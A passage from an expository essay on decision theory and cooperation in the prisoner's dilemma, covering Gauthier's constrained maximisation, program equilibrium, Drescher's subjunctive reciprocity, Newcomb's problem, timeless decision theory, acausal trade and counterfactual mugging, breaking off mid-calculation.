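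The comparison also covers only two dispositions. The philosopher Peter Danielson proposed a third, the reciprocal cooperator, who cooperates only if the other player would cooperate in return but would defect against a player who didn't cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this disposition does as well as constrained maximisation against itself, against constrained maximisers and against people who always defect. It does better against people who always cooperate, scoring 5 points to a constrained maximiser's 3. So Gauthier's argument shows at most that constrained maximisation beats straightforward maximisation, and a less generous disposition would do better in a population with many unconditional cooperators.

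### The problem of going first

Two fully transparent constrained maximisers might still fail to cooperate. Each will cooperate if they expect the other to, and each knows this about the other, but Mintoff points out that it doesn't follow that either will expect the other to cooperate.

An obvious repair is to define constrained maximisers as people who cooperate with exactly those they believe to be constrained maximisers, but this is circular, and we have no independent idea of a constrained maximiser to give it content. Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some other property that both players can check. One candidate is being ready to cooperate when you move second and have seen the other player cooperate. Constrained maximisers could then be people who have this readiness and who cooperate, in the ordinary simultaneous game, with anyone else who has it.

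A similar problem affects any strategy that depends on the other player's strategy. If both players adopt "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their strategies, and nothing determines which will happen. If one of them switches to "do the opposite of the other", no outcome is consistent with both strategies. Nigel Howard (not the Howard who wrote the 1988 paper) avoided these problems by arranging strategies in levels. At the second level, one player can respond to the other's move, for example by imitating it. At the third level, the other player can respond to that choice of response. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium at the third level, where one player imitates and the other cooperates with an imitator but defects otherwise. The scheme doesn't determine which player should take which part, or give either a reason to expect the other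 to carry out a conditional intention when they could gain by ignoring it.

Danielson turned from people to computer programs that could read and run each other. A program's strategy is definite, but the circle can reappear as an endless loop if each program runs the other to predict its move, and then neither ever moves. The simplest way to avoid this is to compare the programs' texts without running either one.

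### Programs that recognise their copies

The economist Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, and Howard described one independently in 1988. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, arrived at the same idea and gave the general theory its name. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each submit a program to a shared computer, and each program decides whether to open its owner's disk space to public use. The owners face a prisoner's dilemma, with opening the space as the cooperative move. They could submit programs that simply cooperate or simply defect. They could also submit this one:

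    IF the other program's text = my text
        THEN cooperate
        ELSE defect

The program relies on the idea, which Tennenholtz credits to the mathematician John von Neumann, that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. The computer supplies the text of both programs. Howard had shown that a program can recognize a copy of itself without being given its own text. A program can't contain a complete quotation of itself, since the quotation would need to contain another, and so on forever, but it can rebuild its text from a stored template. Howard's program, written in the language BASIC, printed "Same Program" when given its own text and "Different Program" when given anything else.

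A program equilibrium is a pair of programs, each able to read the other, such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Two copies of the program above meet this condition:

1. If both players submit it, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points.
2. If you submit anything else, the texts differ, so the other player's program defects.
3. Against a defector you can get at most 1 point, so you can't gain by submitting something else.

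The argument doesn't require the players to be rational in the same way or to know anything about each other's psychology. It also doesn't conflict with the dominance argument, which assumes that the other player's move stays the same whatever you do. Here the other program's move depends on your program's text, so what you submit affects it in the ordinary causal way.

The weakness is in step 2, where "anything else" includes programs that behave the same way. Suppose you and the other player write the same three lines, but you indent the last one by an extra space. The texts no longer match, so both programs defect, and you each get 2 points less than if they had cooperated, as you both intended. Howard was aware of this problem. To cooperate, two strangers who had never been in contact would have to write the same text, character for character.

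Comparing what the programs do would be better than comparing their texts, but no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) replaces full programs with simple decision trees whose branches can depend on what the other player does. Two trees can then cooperate without being identical, though checking whether a consistent outcome exists can still take a great deal of computation. Nakayama proved that there are "kinship-recognizing" programs, which cooperate with their own copies and with a wider class of similar programs. Other researchers have written programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will, or when the two programs are similar enough on some measure.

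Another solution lets programs run each other without looping forever. The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) cooperates outright with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. When two such programs meet, each simulation has a 1% chance of being the last, so the chain has about a hundred steps on average. The last step is cooperation, and every earlier step copies it. A program that always defects gets only 1.04 points on average against this one. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies the other player, except that the earlier rounds here are simulated. An extra space in the other program's code makes no difference, because the program responds to what the other program does.

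### The folk theorem and the choice of equilibrium

Tennenholtz also showed that the trick works far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. In any game, consider the payoff that a player can be sure of when all the others do their worst and the player makes the best of it. This is the player's minimax payoff, which is 1 point in the dilemma. Tennenholtz's theorem is that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when two conditions hold:

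- The payoffs are feasible, meaning that the players would get them from some combination of strategies, with each player randomising independently if necessary.
- The payoffs are individually rational, meaning that nobody gets less than their minimax payoff.

To prove it, he gives every player the same program, which contains a plan for the whole group and a punishment for each member. If all the texts match, each program plays its owner's part in the plan. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the minimax payoff. Since the plan gives everyone at least that much, nobody gains by submitting something else.

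Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after older results about repeated games, in which players can punish a defector in later rounds. Programs that can read each other make the same threat of punishment possible in a game played only once.

The theorem also allows so many equilibria that it creates a serious problem. In the dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and so is a plan in which you always cooperate and the other player cooperates only 40% of the time. You then get 1.2 points on average and the other player gets 4.2. You can't gain by refusing this bad deal alone, because any other text would leave you with at most 1 point. Readable programs therefore make cooperation possible without making it certain or fair. The players still have to settle on one equilibrium, and if their programs compare texts, they also have to settle on one exact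 text. For players who can't communicate, this may be as hard as the original dilemma.

### Adopting a disposition and acting on it

The main objection to Gauthier is that a person, unlike a program, can change their mind after the other player has read their disposition. Suppose you have become a constrained maximiser, and the other player has seen this and already committed to cooperating. Gauthier then has to explain why you shouldn't defect.

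MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, develops the objection by separating three stages: the players shape their characters, assess each other, and then act. Before the assessment, being a constrained maximiser can lead the other player to cooperate. Once the other player has chosen, your disposition only makes you give up 2 points. The reasoning that favoured acquiring the disposition now favours dropping it. If both players are free to reconsider, both can foresee this, and neither will cooperate.

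Gauthier replies that an act is rational if it expresses a disposition that it was rational to adopt. People who are going to reconsider can't win each other's cooperation, so the disposition with the best overall results is one that you won't revoke. Someone who has it does better than someone who judges every act separately, and Gauthier thinks the acts that this success depends on should count as rational.

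MacIntosh answers that the most beneficial disposition overall changes over time. It is a lasting disposition to cooperate before the other player chooses and a disposition to defect afterwards, and Gauthier gives no reason for the earlier verdict to override the later one. If you can't revoke the disposition to cooperate, you will cooperate, but MacIntosh says that the disposition causes your cooperation without making it rational. One might reply that rationality can't require you to drop a disposition you are unable to drop. MacIntosh answers that Gauthier's own principle requires exactly this, and that this is what is wrong with the principle.

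The same difficulty arises in nuclear deterrence, which Gauthier had written about in 1984. A sincere threat to retaliate may prevent an attack. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliation kills many people and can no longer deter it. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt, then retaliating is rational too. Many people who find Gauthier's principle attractive when it recommends keeping promises will find it much less attractive here.

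MacIntosh proposes avoiding the conflict between disposition and act by changing what you want. If you can come to prefer cooperating with people who have suitable preferences of their own, cooperation becomes the best choice by the ordinary standard, and you need no new theory of rational action. But by the time you act, the payoffs in the table no longer describe what you care about, so you have escaped the dilemma instead of cooperating in it. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, connects Gauthier's view with another way to avoid the conflict. This is resolute choice, the idea that a rational person can settle on a plan and carry it out even when a fresh calculation would favour abandoning it. Resolute choice keeps the original payoffs, but a critic like MacIntosh will ask why the plan should still count after it has had its effect.

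Programs avoid the dispute because the player decides only which program to submit, and the program does the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that transparent agents may likewise do better if they can bind themselves to irrevocable "action protocols". That is good advice for anyone designing an agent, but it doesn't give a free person a reason to cooperate at the moment of choice. Gauthier himself gave up constrained maximisation in a 2013 retrospective, "Twenty-Five On".

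## 2006: Drescher's argument for acting on what a choice implies

Gauthier's critics wanted a reason to cooperate that still holds at the moment of choice, after the other player has read your disposition and committed to a move. The computer scientist Gary Drescher tried to supply one in *Good and Real* (2006), a book about how consciousness, choice and ethics fit into a mechanical universe. Drescher agrees with the critics about dispositions, saying in a later online discussion that you still need a reason to act on a disposition when the time comes, unless cultivating it removes the later choice.

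Drescher argues that it can make sense to act for the sake of something your act does not cause, as long as it would be the case if you acted. He uses the term "subjunctive reciprocity" for applying this idea to cooperation. You cooperate because, if you did, others in a similar position would too. Oesterheld describes the book's treatment of the idea as the most extensive he knows. Drescher gave a compact version in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, which starts with a simple computer simulation and ends with the prisoner's dilemma.

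### Choice in a deterministic world

In a thought experiment, a program simulates a small world of intelligent creatures. The program fixes the starting conditions and the rule for what happens next, so the world has only one possible history. One creature stands with a fruit to its right and a cliff to its left. It works out that it would get the fruit if it moved right and would fall if it moved left. It prefers the fruit, so it moves right.

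Drescher thinks choosing is just a computation that selects an action by comparing what would be the case if the agent took each one. In his view, the creature really chooses even though its program settled the outcome in advance, just as a computer really adds a list of numbers even though the total was never in doubt. The creature's comparison helps produce the outcome. A creature that didn't compare, on the grounds that everything was already settled, would do worse. If you were designing creatures to achieve their goals, you would make them choose, and natural selection would favour choosers for the same reason.

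Drescher's summary is "Inalterability does not imply futility". Many philosophers would accept this step, since the view that choice is compatible with determinism is common. One reader of the talk complained that even "inalterable" is too strong. The reader argued that although the same past and laws can't lead to a different action, that doesn't make the action unavoidable, because it depends on the choice. The reader acknowledged that this correction doesn't undermine the main argument.

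The creature never moves left, yet it has to be right about what would happen if it did. Drescher calls the link between an action and what would then be the case the "would be-if" relation, or the subjunctive relation. Causal decision theorists need something like it too. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the earliest versions of their theory assume there is always a fact about which outcome would result from each option. So both sides choose by asking what would happen, but they disagree about what to hold fixed when you imagine choosing differently. Causal decision theorists hold fixed everything that your act doesn't cause, and Drescher thinks this is sometimes a mistake.

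### The raised hand

Drescher's first example of such a mistake uses a made-up property, P, of the state of the whole universe at one moment. A state has P if the laws of physics, applied to it, lead to Drescher's right hand being up exactly a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have had P a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand now, and if he wants it to have lacked P, he only has to keep his hand down.

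In a deterministic universe, Drescher can't reasonably raise his hand and still expect the past state to have lacked P. Raising his hand neither changes nor causes the past state, since causes come before their effects, but he says he has exactly as much choice about P as about his hand. If he wanted the past state to have had P but kept his hand down because nobody can change the past, he would be repeating the fatalist's mistake.

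The example is easy to accept because P is really a fact about the hand, stated indirectly. Nobody would care about P for its own sake. The money in Newcomb's problem, by contrast, is a physical thing that is already in the box or not, and you want it for ordinary reasons. So the raised hand shows at most that an odd goal like P makes sense.

A critic can also deny that P depends on the hand at all. In a deterministic universe, if you had acted differently, either the past or the laws would have been different. Lewis's theory of counterfactuals usually keeps the past fixed and allows a small breach of the laws just before the act. Suppose Drescher raised his hand. On that reading, if he had kept it down, the universe a billion years ago would have been just the same, and our actual laws, applied to it, would still have implied a raised hand, so P would still have been true.

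Drescher mentions Lewis's theory and a newer one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and says that neither is necessarily the right one for making choices. Causal decision theorists face a difficulty here too. Many people feel that the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same whatever you had chosen, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reports that giving up this intuition is widely thought to cause problems for causal decision theory. Gallow argues that the theory is consistent with the intuition, but Schwarz, who defends the theory, isn't convinced.

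A bigger worry for Drescher is that the example justifies too much. In a deterministic universe, everything you do implies many facts about the past. In Skyrms's case, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. If you light a cigarette, the past must have been one that led to your smoking, and such pasts contain the lesion more often than others do. Few people think this is a reason not to smoke. So Drescher needs a relation between choices and facts that covers the contents of the predictor's box but not the lesion.

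Drescher found a gap in the common suggestion that you can already feel your craving, so lighting the cigarette gives you no further evidence about the lesion. If everyone craves cigarettes and a gene only makes the craving stronger, you may be unable to tell whether your craving is the strong kind. Smoking would then still be evidence that you have the gene.

### Newcomb's problem with the money in plain view

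Drescher's version of Newcomb's predictor takes a very detailed snapshot of your surroundings a few minutes before you choose, then runs a simulation faster than real time to see what you will do. If you take only the opaque box, the universe at the time of the snapshot must have been in a state that leads to that choice. The simulation would have shown this, so the million is in the box. The case has the same structure as the raised-hand example, except that a prize now depends on P. Drescher admits that such a predictor is physically implausible but says it is logically possible.

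People who take both boxes sometimes compare the problem to an exam that gives marks only for wrong answers. Drescher thinks the comparison fails because the student doesn't know about the marking scheme, whereas you know exactly how the predictor fills the box and can take that into account.

He then makes both boxes transparent. The predictor now simulates what you would do if you saw a million dollars in the large box. It fills the box if the simulation shows you taking that box alone, and leaves it empty if the simulation shows you taking both. What you would do on seeing an empty box makes no difference to the predictor. If the predictor never errs, there are four possibilities:

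| If you saw the million, you would take | If you saw an empty box, you would take | The large box holds | You get |
|---|---|---|---|
| the large box | the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| the large box | both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| both | the large box | nothing | $0 |
| both | both | nothing | $1,000 |

Some readers thought that the person in the third row made the problem incoherent, because this person takes only the large box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. Drescher answered that the rules don't require an empty box to match what the person then does. The simulated person saw a million in the large box and took both boxes, so the real person finds the large box empty.

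Suppose you walk in and see the million. Drescher says you should take only the large box and leave the $1,000. If you took both, the earlier state of the universe would have been one that leads you to take both on seeing a million, so the predictor would have left the large box empty. You can see that it isn't empty, so you are reasoning about a situation that contradicts the facts. Drescher accepts this contradiction, which also arises when the creature by the cliff reasons about a move it never makes.

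Drescher disagrees with evidential decision theory here. As Schwarz points out, the theory recommends taking both boxes once you can see the money, because your choice gives you no new evidence about it. Schwarz also found that many students who take one box in the original problem want to do the same when the boxes are transparent, so evidential decision theory can't be what persuades them.

Before you enter the room, you can expect far more money if you would leave the thousand than if you would take both, as in the original problem. After you have seen the million, the comparison is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Gauthier faced the same gap between the value of being a certain kind of person and the value of acting like one. Drescher responds that the second comparison is wrong, since the million would not be there if you took both. In the talk he concedes that this is too "shockingly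 counter-intuitive" for him to hope to argue for decisively in the time he has, so he points out instead that people who disagree with him never see the million.

Drescher also considers a version of the problem in which a random event has gone against you and you find the large box empty. He argues that it is rational to give up the thousand even then, for the sake of the million you would have received if the event had turned out differently. This is consistent with his view of the earlier case, because in both he tells you to set aside something you have learned. A reader who accepts his argument has to accept this stronger conclusion too.

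### The dilemma between correct solvers

The last step of the talk drops the predictor. Two players each write down "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, each gets $99, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting always earns you $1 more than cooperating, so cooperating in effect means paying $1 to give the other player $99.

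Each player cares only about their own money, and the game has no later consequences. Drescher also assumes that both players are competent enough to find the correct answer, that each knows this about the other, and so on. From there his argument is very close to Hofstadter's. If I were to cooperate, cooperating would be what correct solvers do here, so the other player would cooperate too and I would get $99. If I were to defect, so would the other player, and I would get $1.

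Drescher adds a defence of the sentence that Hofstadter admitted sounded like voodoo, "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C". He considers this the same kind of conditional that the creature by the cliff used. Anyone who makes a choice has to ask what would be true if they did something they may never do.

It is less clear that Drescher avoids the circularity in Hofstadter's argument. If defecting is correct, my cooperating might only mean that I made a mistake. Drescher holds my competence fixed and lets the correct answer vary, while his critic does the reverse.

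Drescher and Hofstadter both use analogies from arithmetic, but Drescher's doesn't settle which of them is right. You can predict my answer to a sum by adding the numbers yourself, but if you were to say that 6 + 6 is 13, I would still say 12, because we hold the correct answer fixed in arithmetic. Drescher could reply that the correct answer to a sum doesn't depend on what would happen if you gave it, whereas the correct move in the dilemma does. But the two sides disagree about whether the other player's move would follow yours, so Drescher would need a theory of the subjunctive relation to support this reply.

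Drescher's payoffs also make cooperation look easier than it often is. If a and b are again the chances that the other player cooperates when you cooperate and when you defect, the expected payoff is 99a for cooperating and 1 + 99b for defecting. Cooperating is therefore better whenever a exceeds b by more than 1/99, or about one percentage point. If the other player is equally likely to match either move, they need to match yours only about 50.5% of the time, compared with about 71% under the standard points. A reader who finds Drescher's example persuasive may be responding partly to how little there is to gain by defecting.

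### Helping people who will never help you

Drescher admits that two players in real life are rarely as alike as the argument requires. But he thinks the argument covers more cases than Hofstadter applied it to, because the person you help doesn't have to be the person who helps you.

Suppose you find a stranded motorist on an empty road at night. Stopping would take half an hour and spare the motorist a miserable night. Nobody is watching, and you will never meet again, so you can expect nothing in return. But you may be stranded one day, and another driver will then face the same decision about you. If both decisions come from the same reasoning, Drescher's argument gives you a reason to stop, because your stopping would imply that the other driver would stop too.

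The payoffs from his dilemma show how this can work. Three people in a ring each start with $1, which they can pay to give the next person $99. If all three pay, each ends up with $99, though no two of them have exchanged anything. Indirect help like this usually depends on reputation, as people help those they know have helped others, but here nobody needs to find out what anyone else did. Oesterheld credits Drescher with pointing out that superrationality removes the need for reciprocity.

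Drescher also thinks you may have a reason to help when you already know that others have helped you. Suppose that a stranger stopped for you last year. On the evidential calculation, a and b are now both 1, so defecting is worth $100 and cooperating $99. Drescher recommends cooperating anyway, just as he recommends leaving the thousand when you can see the million. If you were to drive past, people in your position would do the same, and last year's stranger would have left you by the road.

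The comparison with the transparent boxes is weaker than Drescher suggests. The predictor examined you and would have left the box empty if you had been a different sort of person, whereas the stranger knew nothing about you. The argument therefore depends on the claim that you and the stranger decided by the same reasoning. If the stranger stopped out of habit or fear of God, your driving past would imply nothing about what the stranger did. Many people feel that they ought to pass on a kindness, but gratitude may explain this without any theory of choice.

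### "Everyone cooperates except me"

If your choice settles how everyone in a position like yours will act, you might look for a rule that suits you better than general cooperation, such as "everyone cooperates except me". In Drescher's dilemma, this rule would earn you $100 instead of $99. On the road, other people would always stop for you while you never stopped for them.

Whether the rule could work depends on what "me" means. If it means whoever is following the rule, then everybody who adopts it is exempt, everybody defects, and you get $1. If it means one particular person, say Gary Drescher, then Drescher would do very well if others followed it. But they would have no reason to, because the same reasoning that leads Drescher to exempt himself would lead Yudkowsky, for example, to exempt himself instead.

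Drescher discusses a single game between himself and Yudkowsky. The two share a way of deciding only at a level of abstraction that leaves out who they are. Each values his own points, but the shared computation has neither bias, so it can't produce a rule that favours one of them by name. Drescher prefers to start from two separate people and conclude that each has a choice about what the other does, rather than say that they are in some sense the same agent.

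This reply rules out exemptions by name and exemptions for irrelevant features. If you adopt the rule "everyone stops except people with red hair" because you have red hair, parallel reasoning gives everyone else an exemption for some feature of their own. Exemptions for relevant features are harder to rule out. Suppose your car never breaks down. You might then adopt the rule "everyone stops except people who will never need help". People who will need help can't copy this reasoning, because the exemption wouldn't apply to them. Those who can copy it lose nothing when the rest of their group stops cooperating, so the argument gives them little reason to cooperate.

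### From the Golden Rule to "deriving ought from is"

The Golden Rule is to treat others as you would like them to treat you, and Kant's categorical imperative is to act only on principles that you could will everyone to follow. Drescher notes that many writers had already seen a resemblance between these rules and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. He adds that a self-interested person has a reason to follow them, because how you treat others implies something about how others treat you. On his account, "How would I like it if others treated me that way?" is therefore a practical question as well as the moral appeal it usually is.

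Kant meant his imperative to bind people regardless of what they want, but Drescher's rule depends on your desires. You give up $1 because you want the $99 that you would then receive. Someone who didn't care about the money would have no reason to follow the rule.

This also limits the claim in the title of his seventh chapter, "Deriving Ought From Is". Philosophers often credit Hume with the point that we can't derive what we ought to do from facts alone. Drescher starts from facts about how choices are related and from the goals a person already has, which he does not derive. He arrives at an "ought" of the same kind as "if you want to stay dry, you ought to take an umbrella". The surprising result is that someone with purely selfish goals ought to make a real sacrifice for a stranger's benefit. Later writers took up the separate question of whether that amounts to a morality, and whom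 it would protect.

### A predictor is not a fellow player

Wei Dai, who was working on another new decision theory, thought Drescher's argument failed at the step from Newcomb's problem to the prisoner's dilemma, which Lewis had claimed differ only in "inessential trappings." A predictor who simulates you follows your thinking and has nothing to gain by departing from it. A fellow player has money at stake and is trying to reason about you, so each of you would profit from having a thought the other doesn't have.

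Suppose you think of a clever argument for defecting, and the other player will cooperate unless they think of it too, which has probability q. By Drescher's reasoning, if you would set the argument aside, so would anyone like you who found it, and you would get $99. If you would act on it, so would they, and you could expect 100 − 99q dollars. Acting on it is therefore better only if q is below 1/99, or about 1%. With the standard points, however, acting on it is worth 5 − 4q points and setting it aside is worth 3, so acting on it is better whenever q is below 50%.

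One reply is that looking for such an argument is already a kind of defection. If you are the sort of reasoner who looks for one, a similar player will too, and you should both expect to end up with less. This reply is good when the players are alike at every stage of their thinking, but poor when they share only a general outlook and one of them is quicker or luckier. Dai's point shows that someone could accept everything Drescher says about Newcomb's problem and still defect against another person, though it doesn't show that Drescher's conclusion is false.

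### The causal decision theorist's reply

Causal decision theorists reject the argument at a much earlier step. They say that when both boxes are transparent, you can see that you are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. People who would take the larger amount rarely get the chance, but on this view that is due to how the predictor treats people and doesn't affect which amount you should take when both are in front of you.

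Drescher relies heavily on the fact that people who take one box end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares later argued the same way, and Schwarz takes them to mean that we should judge the rationality of a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. In *Poor one-boxers*, Schwarz answers with a case in which people who take both boxes end up richer. Every day you receive an ordinary payment of either $100 or $1,000, and you then face a small Newcomb problem. Your choice today affects tomorrow's ordinary payment, but you care only about today. People who follow evidential decision theory take one box and have $200 to spend on most days, while those who follow causal decision theory take both and have $1,010.

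The case shows that you can't identify the rational choice just by who has more money, because a situation can favour either kind of person. But it is a bigger problem for evidential decision theory than for Drescher. Someone who reasoned as he does could say, "If I were to take both boxes today, I would have taken both yesterday, and my payment this morning would have been $1,000", and so might well take both boxes and be rich.

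No experiment could settle the matter, because the rival theories disagree only about the results of choices that nobody made, a point Oesterheld cites from Yudkowsky. If Drescher cooperates with a similar player and both receive $99, Drescher will say that defecting would have earned him $1. A causal decision theorist will say that it would have earned him $100, because the other player would have cooperated anyway.

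Causal decision theorists also haven't settled how to interpret "would". In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz says he is generally happy with causal decision theory but worries about how exactly to spell out what it means to suppose that you make a certain choice. Gallow describes versions that assume there is always a fact about what would have happened, versions that assume only a fact about the chances, and versions that assume neither. All of these recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so causal decision theorists can answer the main example without settling the details. Drescher can't, because his recommendation depends on the missing part of his theory.

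### Replacing the relation with a diagram

Peter McCluskey, a blogger who later built a moral system partly on *Good and Real*, agreed with the book's conclusions but not with its reasoning. In a 2009 review, McCluskey describes the subjunctive relation as something between a correlation and a cause, and sees no reason to treat it as more than a correlation unless it is a cause. McCluskey thinks that taking one box causes the money to be there. This sounds less strange if you make a choice some time before you notice it, because the predictor may then be detecting a choice that already exists.

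That might explain a snapshot taken a few minutes earlier. But Drescher had objected to a similar theory that the predictor could have taken the snapshot before you were born. You would still do better by taking one box, even though you couldn't have chosen by then in any ordinary sense. McCluskey's suggestion is also hard to apply to the prisoner's dilemma, where neither player's choice has to come before the other's.

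McCluskey later recommended a set of causal diagrams as a replacement for the subjunctive relation. They come from Anna Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009), which uses Pearl's method for working out what would have happened. You draw the relevant facts as points and connect causes to their effects with arrows. To find out whether more people would have gone to the beach last Wednesday if it had been sunny, you set the weather to "sunny" and ignore whatever normally determines the weather. You leave the day of the week as it was and recalculate the number of visitors. To apply this to a choice, you have to decide which point to set, and Salamon compares three options:

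- **The action.** The prediction isn't an effect of your action, so it stays the same whatever you do. An agent that reasons in this way takes both boxes. This is causal decision theory.
- **The agent's innards.** The physical workings of your brain cause your action, and they also cause the prediction, because the predictor scanned them. This agent takes one box. It cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma only if having a cooperative brain would physically cause the other player to cooperate.
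- **The output of the agent's computation.** This point stands for the result of the abstract calculation that your brain carries out. Arrows lead from it to your action, to the prediction, and to the action of anyone else who carries out the same calculation. This agent takes one box. It also cooperates with a player who has no way of examining it, if it thinks the other player is likely enough to be running the same calculation.

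The diagrams show how Drescher's proposal differs from Gauthier's. Gauthier's players can read each other's characters, so setting the innards is enough for them to cooperate. Players who have no contact need to choose in the way the third diagram shows. That diagram represents Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which he summarises in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* as choosing as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you carry out.

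But the third diagram's arrows are the hardest to accept as causes, because an abstract calculation has no location and sends no signals. A critic in the discussion of Salamon's post compared the calculation to phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed was released in burning, and suggested relating the two brains to each other directly. If the arrows don't stand for ordinary causes, the diagram shows Drescher's relation more clearly but doesn't explain it.

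Drescher had a similar reservation about timeless decision theory. Drawing one point and connecting it to both players' choices assumes that the choices would change together, which the argument was supposed to establish. He had already criticised the philosopher John Leslie for telling people to choose as though they were also choosing for agents with a similar causal structure. He illustrated the problem with two descriptions of the transparent boxes. You should leave the thousand if a single variable represents both your decision and the predictor's simulation of it, but take both boxes if these are separate variables that merely happen to have the same value. Drescher thought the first description was correct, but he wanted a theory that would explain why.

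### What Drescher left open

Drescher did not claim to have such a theory. He called the arguments in the talk "merely intuitive" and described his examples with Daniel Dennett's phrase "intuition pumps". He said that a fully convincing case would need an account of the "would be-if" relation, which he had not given. He offered instead a list of answers that a good theory would have to reach to spare us from regretting our own rationality. This approach starts from the answers rather than from a theory, and a causal decision theorist who doesn't mind that regret has no reason to accept the list. Drescher called the theory sketched in his book "a modified evidentialist theory", and later wrote that he knew of no worked-out theory he found convincing.

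Drescher also acknowledged that the argument assumes everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is. He hoped to show that the choices of people with limited rationality are still linked, perhaps more weakly, in a way that would justify cooperating. He knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of this and called it an open question. With his payoffs, a link of just over one percentage point would be enough, but he had no way of measuring whether the link between two real people is that strong.

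In the talk, Drescher said that a more rigorous theory would most likely come from the work of Yudkowsky and others. After reading an outline of timeless decision theory, he considered the theory more promising than any other he knew of, including his own.

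## 2009 to 2014: trade between agents that can only predict each other

Drescher's players cooperate because they decide in similar ways. But Newcomb's predictor can have a good model of the person choosing between the boxes without resembling that person. Two very different agents with good models of each other might each do something the other wants because it expects the other to reciprocate.

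Acausal trade is an exchange of benefits between agents who do not interact and rely on predicting each other. Joshua Fox and others began an article about it in 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. They say the traders need not be alike, share any goals or have direct evidence that the other exists. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* calls such trade speculative, and nobody has observed an example between distant strangers.

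### A worked example

In the essay *acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch, who has proved several theorems about cooperation between programs, imagines two civilisations too far apart for any signal to pass between them. One cares about animals and the other about beautiful paperclips. The first gives to the second by making paperclips at home, and the second gives to the first by letting some of its own animals live happily.

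Suppose two agents each have resources worth 1 to themselves and 10 to the other. If both give their resources away, each gets 10, and if both keep them, each gets 1. If only one gives, the giver gets 0 and the other gets 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which giving is the cooperative move.

Let a again be the probability that the other gives if you give, and b the probability that it gives if you don't. Your expected payoffs are:

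- Giving: 10a
- Keeping: 1 + 10b

On the evidential calculation, giving is the better choice when a − b is greater than 1/10, meaning that your giving raises the probability that the other agent gives by more than one tenth. A causal decision theorist will still keep the resources, because keeping them is the dominant move.

Suppose the other civilisation gives exactly when it predicts that you will, and its predictions are right with probability q. Then a = q and b = 1 − q, so giving is better than keeping when q is above 55%. If q is 90%, giving is worth 9 and keeping is worth 2.

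### What the trade requires

The example takes a lot for granted. A trade of this kind has five requirements:

- **A reason to think the partner exists.** Someone might tell you, or you might infer it, as people infer that there are others much like themselves whom they have never met. If you think there is only a 50% chance that the partner exists, your giving has to raise the probability that an existing partner gives by more than a fifth. If you think the chance is below 10%, no partner could be reliable enough.
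- **Knowledge of what the partner wants.** Making the wrong kind of paperclip wastes your resources and gives the partner nothing. If the partner has only a 50% chance of guessing what you value, its gift is worth 5 to you on average instead of 10, which also doubles your threshold to a fifth.
- **Accurate prediction.** A partner whose predictions are no better than chance is equally likely to give whatever you do.
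- **A choice that depends on the prediction.** If the partner would give in any case, or would never give, then a equals b and you do better by keeping your resources.
- **Something worth giving.** Each side must be able to do something the other values by more than it costs. LessWrong adds that a very weak agent may have nothing to offer a very strong one. Both must also care about things they will never see, as many people care about strangers in distant countries.

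These factors multiply. If there is a 50% chance that the partner exists, a 50% chance that it knows what you want, and your giving would raise the probability that it gives by 50 percentage points, the product is 12.5%, just above the required tenth. If each figure were 40%, the product would be 6.4%, too low to justify giving. One suggestion on LessWrong is that an agent could spread its favours over many possible partners, giving more weight to those more likely to exist.

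Accurate prediction is the hardest requirement to meet. In the discussion *who's afraid of acausal trades*, one sceptic points out that the partner's prediction has to depend on what you actually do. Another contributor says that real acausal traders would know nothing about each other except what they could deduce from their general picture of the universe. Such a partner could at best predict what agents of your kind do, so your choice is evidence about its prediction only if you are typical of that kind. Similarity therefore still matters, but it is similarity to the agents your partner has in mind rather than to your partner.

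### Backing out at the last moment

According to LessWrong, an agent can't gain by planning to give, waiting until its partner has committed itself, and then keeping everything. A good enough predictor would foresee the agent's final act, including any change of mind. With a 90% accurate partner, an agent that plans to give and then backs out can expect 2, the same as one that never planned to give, while an agent that goes through with it can expect 9.

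This answers an agent who hopes to fool the predictor. It doesn't answer a causal decision theorist, who agrees that predictable cheats do badly but says the prediction is already fixed by the time you choose. It also doesn't cover a change of mind that the partner can't foresee. An agent capable of that would gain by cheating, but a partner who knew the agent could do this would expect less from the trade and might not give anything.

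### Counterfactual mugging

Giving is harder to justify when you already know what your partner has done. LessWrong mentions that one trader may live in the other's future. Once the earlier trader's gift has arrived, even evidential decision theory recommends that the later trader keep its resources, so an earlier trader who foresees this will give nothing.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, posted in March 2009, isolates the difficulty. Omega, who is completely honest and can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You will never meet Omega again, and nothing else depends on your answer.

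Refusing seems obviously right, because you can only lose by paying. But before the toss, the policy of paying was worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

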